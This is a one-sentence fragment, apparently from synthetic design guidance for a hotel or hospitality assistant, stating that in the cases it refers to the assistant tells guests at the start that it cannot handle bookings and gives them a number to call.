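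In all these cases, the assistant should tell guests at the start that it can't handle bookings and give them a number to call.
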